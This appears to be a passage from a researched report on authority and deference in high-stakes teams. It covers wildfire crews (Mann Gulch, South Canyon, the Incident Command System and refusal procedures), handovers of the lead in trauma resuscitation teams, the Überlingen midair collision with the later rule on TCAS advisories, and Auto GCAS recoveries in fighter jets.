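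The official inquiry concluded that the men would have lived if they had obeyed Dodge. This is likely for a few of them, but less certain for all sixteen. Weick, following Maclean, describes barely enough room to lie down in the ashes, while Rothermel describes a large area without fuel. None of the men could have known which it would be. Rothermel estimates that those who stopped paused for at most fifteen seconds, and Dodge had to make himself understood in that time, over the noise of the fire.

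Dodge might have done better to explain himself earlier. He was already worried about the thicket when he rejoined the crew, about fifteen minutes before he lit the escape fire. He later had time to tell the crew only what to do, and those orders would have made more sense if he had already told everyone why he was worried. In the latest edition of the *Incident Response Pocket Guide*, which American fire agencies share, the National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG, 2025) asks leaders to explain what has to be done, why, and how things should look when it is finished.

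Crews obeyed a similar order at the Butte fire in Idaho in August 1985. A severe fire trapped 73 firefighters, who lay under reflective shelters for one to two hours while it burned around them. Five went to hospital, and everyone survived. Investigators estimated that at least 60 would have died without the shelters and the large safety zones that crews had cleared beforehand. According to Rothermel, the firefighters were badly frightened, but they followed orders and no one tried to run. They had trained for this, their leaders could reach them by radio, and they had seen the safety zones in advance. Rothermel admits that the comparison is not quite fair to Dodge, because his crew had only just arrived, while the Idaho crews belonged to a large organization that had been on the fire for some time.

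A bulldozer operator on the same fire had no survival training and had to be pulled from the machine and put inside a shelter. Brad Dougherty, a member of a prison crew, received an award for saving the operator. Prison crews have very little formal authority on a fire, but Dougherty had knowledge that the operator lacked and no time to explain it.

### South Canyon and plans that crews do not change

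At South Canyon, in Colorado, crews had hours to act on their doubts about the tactics. On July 6, 1994, they were working downhill through dense oak brush, clearing a fireline, a strip without fuel meant to stop a fire. A cold front brought strong winds, the fire ran up the slope below them, and fourteen firefighters died. Federal investigators found that some firefighters had recognized the danger and questioned the tactics but kept working.

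Existing knowledge was enough to survive the South Canyon fire. Firefighters had long known that building a line downhill toward a fire was dangerous, and NWCG still lists it first among its common tactical hazards. Weather forecasters had predicted the front, but the warning did not reach the crews on the slope. *A "worldview" of disaster*, a case study of this fire, argues that the way an organization views its work affects how its members interpret events. Some organizations focus on what each unit does, while others follow the work from the point of view of the product or the customer. The failure to get the forecast to the crews looks like a weakness of the first approach.

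Barton and Sutcliffe (2009), in *Overcoming dysfunctional momentum*, asked why people find it hard to change course once work is under way. In interviews with 28 people involved in wildland firefighting, they found that people changed course when they stopped to re-evaluate what they were doing. Noticing early warning signs was necessary but not sufficient. Voicing concerns and actively asking others how they saw the situation seemed to prompt re-evaluation. Institutional pressure and self-interest affected whether people then changed course.

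The interview findings fit South Canyon well, where firefighters noticed the danger and some spoke up, but it was not enough. The second behavior, in which a leader asks each crew what worries them, may be more useful because it doesn't depend on a junior person's courage. A leader who asks will hear concerns that nobody would have volunteered. But 28 interviews cannot show how often either behavior works, and people remember a warning differently once they know whether the fire blew up.

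*Learning When to Stop Momentum*, a version for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, lists at least five possible causes of this momentum. They include too much emphasis on acting decisively, and a habit of checking whether work is going to plan without checking the plan itself. Small changes can also add up unnoticed, and people may ignore evidence against the plan or explain it away.

Deference to a presumed expert could cause the same trouble, but it is not one of the four main themes in Barton and Sutcliffe's study, which therefore only weakly supports the idea that deference silences people on fire crews. Mann Gulch is more suggestive, since the men set aside their own alarm when they saw Dodge eating, although he hadn't asked for their trust or told anyone to be quiet. An expert's calm can silence people, and it is particularly misleading when the expert, like Dodge, is more worried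 than he looks.

NWCG warns that fatal and near-fatal fires often occur between 2 and 5 p.m., and suggests pausing at around 2 p.m. to reassess the terrain, weather and fuel. Crews also agree on trigger points, which are conditions under which they will leave. Because the crew made that decision in the morning, nobody has to argue for leaving while on the slope. A trigger point helps only if the crew chose the right condition and somebody is watching for it.

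### The Incident Command System

The Incident Command System (ICS) is the standard way of organizing an emergency response in the United States. According to *What is an Incident Command System?*, it was developed in the early 1970s to fix problems in the response to fast-moving wildfires: too many people reported to one supervisor, agencies had different structures, and reliable information was scarce.

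1. *One person takes command.* The first captain to arrive becomes the incident commander, at least temporarily. Under the formal procedure in FEMA's *Delegation of Authority*, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, a senior official grants the commander authority, ideally in writing. The official still has ultimate responsibility for the incident.
2. *The commander assesses the fire and makes a plan.* NWCG's checklist for a first report covers the fire's location and size, the weather, hazards, access routes, what the fire threatens, and what further help the commander needs. It also includes naming the commander.
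3. *The organization grows.* As more crews arrive, the commander gives them roles and tasks. On a small fire one person may do several jobs that would need separate teams on a large one.
4. *Command changes hands openly.* The outgoing commander briefs the incoming one, and the responders learn who is now in charge.
5. *The organization shrinks.* As the emergency subsides, the commander closes roles and moves or releases the people in them. *Application of Incident Command Structure to clinical trial management* recommends the same practice to medical researchers.

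Under FEMA's rule, commanders keep their authority until the incident ends, a relief commander takes over, or someone removes them for just cause. So a fire chief who arrives at a fire doesn't take command merely by outranking the captain already there.

In practice, the chief's arrival can make it unclear who is in charge. In FireRescue1's *Are you a command coach or a command thief?*, Kristopher Blume, a fire chief in Idaho, describes senior officers who never formally take over but correct the incident commander on the radio or give orders directly to crews. The crews then have two sources of instructions, while the incident commander still has formal authority and answers for the result, much like the officer of the deck on the Greeneville.

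Blume accepts that a senior officer must sometimes take command, for instance when operations are clearly unsafe or the fire has outgrown the captain's abilities. The officer should then announce who is in command, confirm the strategy and objectives, and go over the available crews and the main safety concerns. Blume also wants the officer to give the previous commander a useful job, citing dignity and training. This also keeps the person who knows most about the last hour available in case the briefing left something out.

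The article draws on Blume's experience and on earlier research, and gives no data on how often chiefs take over informally. Part of that research is a 2001 study by Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts, who examined how one fire department used ICS. They wanted to know how such a bureaucratic system, with detailed procedures and fixed ranks, could adapt so quickly. *Integrated System Design* lists the four mechanisms they found:

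- *Structure elaborating.* The commander builds the organization at the scene, adding roles as people arrive and the fire demands them.
- *Role switching.* People move from one position to another as the work changes.
- *Authority migrating.* Decisions on a particular matter move to people with the relevant expertise, while the official positions stay as they are.
- *System resetting.* When an approach isn't working, the responders pull back and reorganize around a new one.

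When authority migrates in the sense used for the carriers, a firefighter who understands a chemical spill may direct how others handle it without becoming their commander. Role switching can look like this, but there the commander gives someone a new job, and the authority comes with the position.

This migration has limits. People near the top of the hierarchy still set the overall objectives and plans, which guide decisions lower down. The chemical specialist may decide how to approach a leaking tank, but not whether to give up the building next door to save the tank. The migration also depends on the commander knowing that the specialist is there. Dodge's crew could not have known that he was an expert on escape fires, because he had only just become one.

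Expanding the organization also has drawbacks. Blume cites Bigley and Roberts on leaders who fill every box in the organization chart out of habit, which takes people away from fighting the fire. Every extra position also adds another route along which information can get lost.

Bigley and Roberts studied a single department, so their evidence, like that from the carriers, cannot show that moving authority makes the work safer. The mechanisms they describe also require responders to have some time. A commander can reset the system when crews can retreat and regroup, but Dodge's crew could not do that after 5:45.

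ICS might still have helped earlier that afternoon. Weick reports that people were often unclear about who was in charge of the crew. Dodge left Hellman in charge for about half an hour, and a proper briefing when he came back would have been a natural time to mention the thicket.

### Refusing an assignment

Firefighters in the United States can also turn down work they think is unsafe. NWCG's January 2025 pocket guide gives the current procedure. The guide is for people in the field, up to the commanders of medium-sized incidents, and each agency decides whether to adopt NWCG's standards. *Summary of Change for NWCG Incident Response Pocket Guide, PMS 461* (Williams, 2024) lists only a change of layout to this procedure since the 2022 edition.

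Every individual has both a right and an obligation to report safety problems, and supervisors should consider them seriously. A person who thinks an assignment is unsafe must also try to identify a safer way to do it. NWCG treats a refusal, which it calls a "turn down", as what happens when someone cannot carry out the assignment as given and cannot negotiate an alternative. It must follow from an assessment of the risks and of whether people can control them. NWCG accepts four grounds:

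- The assignment violates safe work practices.
- Conditions such as weather or terrain make the work unsafe.
- The people assigned lack the necessary qualifications or experience.
- The equipment is defective.

A firefighter who turns down an assignment as given tells the supervisor directly. The firefighter should document the reasons using standard criteria, such as NWCG's ten firefighting orders and eighteen "watch out" situations. The supervisor must then immediately notify the safety officer. If there isn't one, the supervisor should notify the appropriate section chief or the incident commander.

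The supervisor may still give the job to another crew but must tell them that someone turned it down and why. If the hazard remains, or somebody acted unsafely, the person who refused should file a separate safety report. NWCG's web page *Refusing Risk* gives nearly the same procedure but calls for a report without setting those conditions.

NWCG states that refusing a task does not stop the operation. A firefighter's right to refuse is therefore weaker than a carrier sailor's right to suspend flight operations, because the firefighter cannot stop the next crew from doing the task.

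Like the sailor, the firefighter needs no special expertise to refuse a task. Someone who has never cut down a burning tree can refuse to cut one down. The operation continues after a refusal, so the commander keeps control of the whole fire. This matters because one crew's sensible refusal might leave another crew exposed.

The rule about informing the next crew is probably the most valuable part. Without it, a supervisor could keep asking until someone agreed, and the crew that agreed might be the one that understood the danger least. But the supervisor who explains the refusal also gave the original order and still wants the work done, so they could easily make the reasons sound weaker than they were. Notifying the safety officer partly guards against this. The guide gives no figures on how often firefighters refuse or how often the next crew accepts.

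Refusing an assignment works best before a crew has committed itself, when it can usually stay safe by remaining beside its truck. By the time Dodge turned his men around, they had no assignment left to refuse, and nothing they decided could stop the fire behind them. The crews at South Canyon did have time to refuse. Under today's procedure, if firefighters there had questioned the downhill line but gone back to cutting brush, their supervisor would only have had to take the concern seriously. If they had stopped work and refused, the supervisor would also have had to notify a safety officer or the commander and warn any crew asked to take over.

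## Trauma resuscitation teams

Doctors in a trauma unit take urgent orders from near-strangers all day, and the person giving the orders may change several times while they treat one patient. *Dynamic Delegation* (Klein, Ziegert and colleagues, 2006) describes how this works in one American hospital. Dynamic delegation means that a senior doctor repeatedly hands the lead to a junior one and takes it back.

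### The unit and its three leaders

The researchers gave the hospital a false name, but Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of Klein's business school, identifies it as the Shock Trauma Center in Baltimore. It admits more than 7,000 patients a year, most of them badly hurt in car crashes, falls, other accidents, shootings or stabbings. In its resuscitation unit, a team stabilizes each patient, looks for injuries and begins treatment, usually within 15 to 60 minutes. The team then breaks up, and the next patient gets a different nurse and resident, and perhaps a different surgeon.

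Three positions on the team carry leadership:

- *The attending surgeon* is a member of the faculty and has the most experience of trauma surgery.
- *The fellow* has recently finished specialist training and is spending an extra year at the center, including three months supervising in this unit.
- *The admitting resident* is a qualified doctor still training in a specialty, who works in the unit for a month or two and takes charge of this particular patient.

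An anesthesiologist, a nurse, a technician and several other residents complete the team.

Klein and colleagues interviewed 33 members of the unit and spent about 250 hours watching teams treat about 175 patients. When they asked who the leader was, some people named one person, though not always the same person, others named two, and most named three. The researchers concluded that any of the three can lead, but only one does so at a time. The active leader decides the overall plan, such as which injury to treat first, while a more experienced surgeon may be standing silently nearby.

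In a second round of interviews, the researchers showed interviewees a summary of the tentative conclusions and asked whether it was right. About 40 percent accepted it entirely, and the rest suggested refinements. Asking this way invites agreement, so the second round confirms the first less strongly than it appears to.

### How the lead moves

1. *The senior hands over the lead.* Often nobody announces it. The attending steps back from the bed, or never walks up to it, and the fellow starts giving orders. A fellow may be more explicit and tell a resident, "This is your patient."
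2. *The senior watches.* A fellow may stand right behind the resident and ask what comes next, or look in now and then between other jobs. If the case is routine, the attending may leave altogether.
3. *The senior takes the lead back.* The senior comes to the bedside, asks questions and begins to direct the team. One resident said that seniors don't push anyone aside. They speak up more, and the others recognize that someone of higher rank is now in charge.
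4. *The senior returns it.* Once satisfied, the senior steps back and the junior carries on.

Only the more senior physician controls these changes of leadership. A fellow can take over from a resident, and an attending can take over from either, but nobody can take the lead from an attending.

The patient's condition strongly influences when seniors step in. They take or keep the lead when the patient needs immediate treatment to survive, or when the injuries are unfamiliar, especially to the residents. They also step in when a junior is stuck. One fellow let residents run a case until it went beyond their abilities or they needed guidance.

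Seniors delegate more to juniors they trust, and they have to decide quickly whom to trust. A fellow said that in July some residents first try to manage a trauma patient five hours after becoming doctors, and that he would not walk away from one of them. A resident thought seniors could spot a competent junior within two days, partly from how often they agreed with the junior's plans.

How much seniors let juniors do also depends on the seniors' confidence in their own skill. One attending tells his residents, "Whatever you screw up, I can fix," and won't let them attempt anything he couldn't repair. Another did procedures himself, and a resident suspected he was unwilling to delegate what he was not comfortable doing.

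The attending's temperament matters as well. Some attendings are "hands-on" and others "laid back", so the same resident with the same kind of patient may get more authority from one attending than from another. This makes it hard to tell from a takeover alone whether the patient needed it.

Decisions in the trauma unit usually move up, because the highest-ranking surgeon normally knows the most, whereas on a carrier they can move down to specialists as the tempo rises. When that surgeon takes back the lead, decisions move toward expertise, as they do in migration, but handing it over moves them away from the person who knows most. The unit hands over the lead for training, since residents have to practice leading and the center needs juniors who can manage patients with little help after a highway pile-up.

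The lead also shifts over the months of a resident's training. *When should a leader be directive or empowering* (Sims, Faraj and Yun, 2009) describes five stages, based on three years of fieldwork at a trauma center. At first the resident watches while the attending explains decisions aloud. Next the resident recommends what to do, and the attending does it. The resident then carries out procedures with the attending beside them, and later runs the case while the attending watches from the edge of the treatment area. In the last stage the resident has full responsibility, and the attending may be in another part of the center. However, the severity of the injury matters more than the resident's experience, so even a resident in the final weeks of the training year may have to let the attending take over when a patient is dying.

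### One patient from a car accident

Klein and colleagues watched a team led by a fellow receive a car-accident victim who had arrived by helicopter. The attending strolled in a few minutes later, glanced at the patient and the team, and sat down without a word about eight feet from the foot of the bed with a soda and a chart. He apparently saw nothing urgent or unfamiliar enough to bring him to the bedside, and he evidently trusted the fellow to continue.

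A few minutes later the patient moaned several times in pain, which might have meant that the patient was getting worse or that the team had missed an injury. The attending put down his soda, walked over and stood right next to the fellow. He questioned the fellow briefly, which let him check both the patient's condition and the fellow's grasp of the case. Then he told the team which tests and procedures to do, becoming the active leader for a short time.

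After giving his orders, he went back to his chair, and the fellow led again. The researchers took this to mean that he was confident the team could manage without him. If the patient's heart had stopped, he would probably have stayed and worked on the patient himself, as another attending said he does in such cases.

The researchers don't report what the attending was thinking, what the tests found, or whether the fellow was about to order them anyway. The case is good evidence that the lead can move twice within minutes without an argument, but not that these moves helped the patient.

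### How strangers form a team

People in the unit rarely named individuals when they described leadership, talking instead about what "the attending" or "the fellow" would do. Klein and colleagues call this deindividualized leadership, meaning that authority belongs to the position and passes to whoever fills it. A new resident can tell whose orders to follow without knowing a surgeon's reputation or habits. Losing the lead is also less personal, because any attending may take it from any fellow.

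Teams also rely heavily on shared routines when leadership changes during a case. They follow the Advanced Trauma Life Support manual, which sets out what to do first. One anesthesiologist called it "the handbook we are singing from" in the first ten minutes. Because everyone knows the order of the early steps, a new leader can take over partway through. The rotation of attendings also reduces friction, because a fellow who dislikes one attending knows that another will be on duty soon.

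Position is only a rough guide to ability. A fellow admitted that some residents have more years of experience than the fellows who supervise them. Position also doesn't show who is best at placing a breathing tube. Argote and Kahn, in *Study links trauma team familiarity to shorter ICU stays, better outcomes*, report that teams whose members had worked together more often were better at knowing who knew what. Their group analyzed 121 video recordings of real resuscitations, according to Carnegie Mellon University. Patients whose teams were well above average in this knowledge spent about three fewer days in the hospital and nearly two fewer in intensive care. Other differences between the teams or their patients may partly explain these associations. Still, they suggest that familiarity helps even though positions allow strangers to work together.

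Positions also help less when it is unclear who outranks whom. In many American trauma centers, surgeons share the lead with emergency physicians. *Leadership structures in emergency care settings* (Sarcevic and Marsic, 2011), a study of two centers, found that shared leadership between doctors with different specialties and levels of experience often led to conflict and worse care. In a survey, *Collaboration and Decision-Making on Trauma Teams*, however, teams in which more than one person claimed to be a leader rated their collaboration and decisions more highly. But people can be satisfied with a team that is treating patients badly, so the survey is weaker evidence about care.

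### Following protocol and breaking it

*Coordination in Fast-Response Organizations* (Faraj and Xiao, 2006) examines how people at a trauma center coordinate when mistakes can be catastrophic. Much of this coordination depends on protocols, knowledge sharing, and what the paper calls "plug-and-play teaming", in which people can join a team at short notice because they know their roles.

When something new happens, team members may openly dispute one another's judgments, work out together what is going on, do another profession's work, or break protocol. Faraj and Xiao argue that these responses help prevent errors when time is short. But they are contentious, because team members know different things, have reputations to protect, and may be blamed if the patient does badly.

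An unfamiliar case therefore prompts the senior surgeon to take control and gives everyone else more reason to question what the surgeon is doing. These effects can conflict unless the surgeon listens and then decides. But a surgeon who has just taken over an emergency is probably harder to challenge than a resident running a routine case. A fellow cannot take the lead from an attending who is making a mistake, so speaking up is the main protection left.

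Nurses provide some of that protection lower in the hierarchy. They rank below the residents but often know more about the unit's work, and attendings support them when they intervene. One attending told Klein and colleagues that if residents are making mistakes, nurses will fetch the attending or tell the residents to stop. Another described signing a kind of blank order form that makes him responsible for what the nurses do. Nurses therefore have considerable authority over patient care despite their lower formal rank, and residents complain about this every month. However, these examples only show nurses correcting residents, and correcting the attending who signs the form is likely to be harder.

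### Why it is easy to take back the lead

A senior surgeon in this unit can usually resume control in seconds, without a briefing, because the surgeon is in the room and has been looking at the same patient. The surgeon also has the skill to do the work. Attendings spend about 60 to 80 hours a month in the unit, and one said he examines every patient and looks at every scan and laboratory result himself. He thought the constant arrival of new trainees kept him alert. A supervisor who has lost the skill or lost track of events could have the same right to take over but be unable to use it well.

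An attending also doesn't have to justify a takeover in advance, because the team already accepts that attendings may step in at any time. One anesthesiologist quoted by Sims and colleagues still warns residents, before they treat a very sick patient, that he will step in quickly if they don't succeed at once. The residents then know that a takeover may reflect the patient's condition more than poor performance.

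Leaders also delegate more readily when they can easily take authority back. Klein told Knowledge at Wharton that leaders can be comfortable delegating as long as they know they can take back control whenever they see fit. One fellow said that residents get "enough rope to hang themselves but not enough to hang the patient", and compared the resident to a student driver whose instructor has a brake.

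The arrangement is weaker when the surgeon is busy elsewhere, because he keeps the right to intervene but can no longer see when to use it. One attending said that if two patients arrive together, he has to ask whether he can trust the fellow alone for the next ten minutes. The last of the five training stages has the same weakness, since the attending may be in another part of the building, and it is suitable only because the resident has earned more trust by then. Even when the attending is close by, taking over cannot undo an injury that a resident has already caused, so seniors have to decide beforehand which mistakes they could repair.

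### Evidence about patients

Klein and colleagues suggest that dynamic delegation makes teams more reliable while also training their junior members. They explain how it might do this, but their study cannot show that it does. They studied one center, described its teams as a group, and did not compare patients' outcomes under different ways of leading. They saw few conflicts or errors, but their observers had no medical training and stood ten feet away, so they would have missed many errors. Klein and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and do not claim to have found the best system for trauma care.

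A year earlier, Yun, Faraj and Sims (2005) had tested a related idea quantitatively in *Contingent Leadership and Effectiveness of Trauma Resuscitation Teams*. They compared directive leaders, who make the decisions themselves, with empowering leaders, who delegate them. Directive leadership was more effective when injuries were severe or the team was inexperienced. Empowering leadership was more effective when injuries were less severe or the team was experienced, and it gave people more opportunities to learn.

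These results support two of the conditions that Klein and colleagues describe, but the test only compared leadership styles and measured team effectiveness. It did not examine repeated changes of leader during one case or whether patients recovered. The support is also not fully independent, because Xiao worked on both Klein's study and the coordination study with Faraj. Sims and colleagues cite the coordination study for details of their own fieldwork, so much of this research probably comes from the same hospital.

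Other research mostly examines whether a team has a good leader. *Leadership and Teamwork in Trauma and Resuscitation*, a review of 16 studies, found that effective leadership was associated with better processes of care. In one of those studies, teams with a designated leader more often completed the second, fuller examination of the patient and formed a treatment plan. This evidence supports making clear who is leading, but it doesn't show when someone else should take over.

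Fernandez and colleagues (2020) showed in a randomized trial that researchers can study leadership experimentally with real patients. They gave some residents four hours of simulation-based leadership training and others the standard orientation, then recorded them leading resuscitations. Sixty residents completed the study, and the training changed how residents led. A similar trial of dynamic delegation could give attendings different rules for when to step in, record each change of leader, and compare patient outcomes.

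## Aircraft collision avoidance: when the machine takes precedence

On the night of July 1, 2002, an air traffic controller ordered the crew of a Russian airliner to descend while a device in their cockpit signaled them to climb. Everyone in a trauma unit knows in advance that an attending's orders outrank a fellow's, but the crew had no such settled ranking between the controller and the device. They followed the controller. The crew of another aircraft followed their own device and also descended, and the two aircraft collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard.

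### The last minute over Überlingen

The device was TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. It warns pilots about nearby aircraft and, if a collision looks likely, issues a "resolution advisory" to climb or descend, which the pilots fly by hand. Both aircraft carried the same version, and investigators found no sign that either unit had malfunctioned.

One aircraft was a Tupolev Tu-154M flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. The other was a Boeing 757 freighter flying from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots. Both were at 36,000 feet, on courses that crossed at right angles. The times below come from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), for which Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, used flight recorders, radar and the Tupolev's TCAS memory to reconstruct what followed.

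| Seconds to collision | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic while the copilot is out of his seat |
| 43 | The controller orders a quick descent | |
| 36 | TCAS advisory to climb, just as the crew start down | TCAS advisory to descend, which the captain follows |
| 33 | The copilot points out that TCAS "says climb" | |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order, and the crew acknowledge it | |
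| 22 | | Advisory to descend faster |
| 13 | | The crew report a "TCAS descent" by radio |
| 8 | Advisory to climb faster | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Zurich controller was working alone because his colleague had gone to rest, a practice that managers had tolerated for years. He was moving between two screens and two radio frequencies, and a faulty telephone line kept him from arranging a late arrival at another airport. Maintenance had switched off the visual alert that would have warned him of the conflict about two and a half minutes before the collision. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but couldn't reach him by phone.

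The controller would have had to order the descent a minute earlier to keep the aircraft properly separated. Once he saw the Tupolev going down, he thought he had solved the problem and turned to the other arrival. He never learned that either crew had received an advisory, because TCAS did not send advisories to his screen and he missed the Boeing's radio call. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was on their right, so their commander was searching that side while it approached from the left.

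Five people sat in the Tupolev's cockpit. The man in command was an instructor and the airline's chief pilot. The copilot, who had no assigned job on this flight, sat behind the front seats. The BFU thinks he probably understood TCAS well. He twice mentioned the advisory to climb and questioned the descent, but the instructor replied that the controller was guiding them down, and nobody pursued the matter. Unlike the technician on the Greeneville, the copilot reported the most important fact, but he lacked the standing to make his commander reconsider.

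BFU also finds the commander's decision understandable. The controller sounded urgent and had mentioned the other traffic, so he seemed to have the situation under control. None of the Tupolev's crew had practiced with TCAS in a simulator. The controller started speaking only seven seconds before the TCAS advisory, and BFU assumes the crew would have followed the advisory if he had not spoken first.

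### Rules that ranked the two differently

The rules in force that night would not have settled the matter for a pilot who knew them all.

- Operating procedures from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil flying, left pilots their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. They did not cover a controller who contradicted TCAS.
- An ICAO annex on technical specifications warned against maneuvering opposite to an advisory. BFU considered this clear but badly placed.
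- ICAO's training guidance from 1997 was the plainest. ICAO (2002) reminded governments after the collision that, under this guidance, a pilot with conflicting instructions should follow the advisory.
- The Tupolev's flight manual treated the controller's instructions as a primary means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional one. Elsewhere it prohibited maneuvers contrary to an advisory, while a table in the same manual labeled the response to one a "recommendation to the crew".
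- The TCAS manufacturer's guide described the system as a "backup" to air traffic control, but also required pilots to follow advisories that conflicted with a controller's clearance.

"Backup" was a poor word for TCAS because it could mean either a substitute when no controller is available or a last defense when the controller has already failed to keep aircraft apart. The designers meant the last defense, so the controller's instructions should matter least when TCAS issues an advisory.

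The Boeing's crew had clearer guidance never to maneuver against an advisory and had practiced in a simulator, but even their training had not included a controller who contradicted TCAS.

### Why a mixture of obeying and disobeying is dangerous

TCAS chooses the maneuvers for two equipped aircraft as a pair.

1. Each unit sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track their distance and altitude.
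2. It predicts when they will be closest. It first issues a traffic warning, which prepares the crew but doesn't call for a maneuver.
3. If the danger continues, the two units exchange messages and select opposite directions. The Boeing was about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, so its advisory was to descend and the Tupolev's was to climb, which kept their paths from crossing.
4. Each pilot should begin the maneuver within five seconds and reach 1,500 feet a minute.
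5. When the aircraft are safely apart, TCAS announces "clear of conflict", and the pilots go back to the altitude that the controller assigned.

If both crews had responded in this standard way, each aircraft would have moved about 700 feet, leaving roughly 1,400 feet between them. Switzerland's comments, which BFU published with its report, cite a simulation in which the aircraft passed safely when both crews obeyed the first advisories.

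The controller's plan would also have worked by itself. The Tupolev lost about 1,100 feet before the collision, so if the Boeing's captain had ignored TCAS and stayed level, the aircraft would have missed each other by about that much. They collided because one crew followed the controller's plan and the other followed TCAS, which had given both crews coordinated instructions.

Ignoring an avoidance instruction is less dangerous than doing the opposite. If the Tupolev had stayed level, the Boeing's descent alone would have separated them. The worst combination is one crew following its instruction while the other does the opposite of its own, because the first crew's maneuver then cancels the gap the second is trying to create.

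The version of TCAS on both aircraft could respond to this by reversing an advisory partway through an encounter, but only if one aircraft had moved more than 100 feet past the other in the new direction. The designers set such conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have made pilots distrust the system. At Überlingen the two aircraft descended at nearly the same rate and stayed within 100 feet of each other, so TCAS issued no reversal.

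Each crew therefore needs to know which instruction the other crew will follow. The choice depends partly on expertise, and TCAS had fresher information than the controller, whose radar updated only every twelve seconds. But even an expert pilot couldn't have discussed the choice with the Boeing's captain in 36 seconds. A rule that both crews had learned beforehand would have made that discussion unnecessary.

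### The new rule and how pilots follow it

The problem had already appeared over Japan on January 31, 2001, when two wide-bodied jets nearly collided after a controller's instruction conflicted with TCAS and a crew maneuvered against an advisory. Passengers and crew were hurt. According to ICAO's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System II (ACAS II)* (2003), the investigation report was dated July 12, 2002, eleven days after Überlingen.

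ICAO then strengthened its rules, as the BFU had urged in October 2002. Under ICAO's *Procedures for Air Navigation Services* (2003), pilots must respond to an advisory immediately, even if a controller instructs otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never maneuver opposite to the advisory. Warnings of a stall, dangerous wind shear or nearby ground still take precedence over TCAS advisories. Flight Safety Foundation's *Bracing the Last Line of Defense Against Midair Collisions* (2004) dates the amendment to November 2003.

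The procedures also specify how authority returns. Pilots deviate no more than the advisory requires, tell the controller as soon as they can, and promptly return to their clearance once the conflict is over. Meanwhile, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path and is not responsible for separating it from other aircraft. That responsibility resumes when the controller acknowledges that the aircraft is back on its clearance, or gives it a new one that the crew accept.

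ICAO still left pilots "full authority" to choose the best course of action. This is in tension with the duty to obey advisories, but it covers cases in which following one would put the aircraft in a different danger. BFU accepts in principle that pilots should have the final decision, but argues that in practice they have no better basis for it than TCAS.

Pilots often do not carry out the advisories properly. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) of EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organization, examined 1,176 advisories using a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. A strict comparison with the required climb or descent rates gave 38 percent compliance after eight seconds and 55 percent after twelve. A second method, which allowed for pilots' reaction time and the aircraft's initial movement,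 gave about 55 percent at both points. For advisories to climb or descend, compliance never exceeded 33 percent by either method.

Most of these failures were milder than the Tupolev's. Under the second method, about 40 percent of responses to climb and descend advisories were in the right direction but too weak, and only about 5 percent were in the wrong direction. FlightGlobal, apparently reporting on an earlier edition, put opposite reactions at up to 22 percent. Michalski and Drozdowski suspect the stricter method counts too many of these.

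In 84 percent of the encounters, only one of the two aircraft received an advisory, so the other crew had no instruction to disregard. In the rest, if each crew decided independently and complied around 55 percent of the time, exactly one of them would comply in about half the encounters. That would be a concern, although even a weak response in the right direction increases the separation between the aircraft.

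An earlier EUROCONTROL study, reported by Fortune (2015), found that about 25 percent of pilots failed to take the correct action, rising to 36 percent for follow-up alarms. The studies measured compliance differently, so the newer figures don't necessarily mean pilots got worse. Both studies also postdate the new rule, so neither shows how much it helped. TCAS is still valuable when pilots comply imperfectly. Blajev and Drozdowski's *TCAS RA not followed* cites an estimate that it cuts the risk of a midair collision about fivefold, and more if pilots comply better.

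The radar data do not show why pilots fail to comply, but poor training is one possible reason. In the *TCAS RA Survey*, about 5 percent of pilots involved in such events reported no TCAS training in the previous five years, and training covered less common advisories, such as those that require crossing the other aircraft's altitude, only around 30 percent of the time.

Another answer is to let the aircraft fly the maneuver. Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* promotes functions that link TCAS to the autopilot and to the pilot's steering display. The A380 and A350 can climb or descend without any action by the pilot, according to 50SkyShades' *Risks from in-flight pilot error persist*. ICAO's rule gave TCAS precedence over the air traffic controller, but on other aircraft the pilot at the controls still has actual authority over the maneuver.

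### Pulling a fighter away from the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes the controls itself to stop fighter pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground when they are unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on something else. Such crashes account for 75 percent of deaths in F-16s, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*.

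The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) uses the aircraft's position and motion to repeatedly calculate the path the jet would follow if an automatic recovery began now, and compares that path with a digital terrain map. When the path would barely clear the ground, the system rolls the jet upright and pulls up. Host's *Lockheed Martin begins integration of Auto GCAS into F-35As* describes a sequence in which the system prompts the pilot, takes control temporarily if the pilot does not respond, and then returns control.

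Fighter pilots fly low and dive toward the ground on purpose, so a system that intervened early would interrupt good flying and pilots would want it off. Waiting also makes the decision easier, because an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already, and the lack of a response is good evidence that something is wrong. But the calculation has to be right the first time, because waiting leaves almost no room for a second attempt.

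The pilot can still override the system with a paddle switch on the control stick, Defence Blog notes. Even if the pilot is unconscious and can't use the switch, control returns once the jet is clear of the ground, and the system remains ready to act again if the pilot has not recovered.

In May 2016, an F-16 pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training maneuver, and Auto GCAS rolled the jet upright and recovered it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor*. The pilot later met the engineers and test pilots who had worked on the system. Air Force Reserve Command reports that they met in an auditorium named after a test pilot who died with a photographer in the 2001 crash of a jet without Auto GCAS.

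According to AFRL, which gives the highest official count, the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, up from 10 aircraft and 11 pilots in an earlier AFRL statement. The system reached the F-35 in 2019. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows that Air Force technicians were still maintaining it on F-16s in March 2026.

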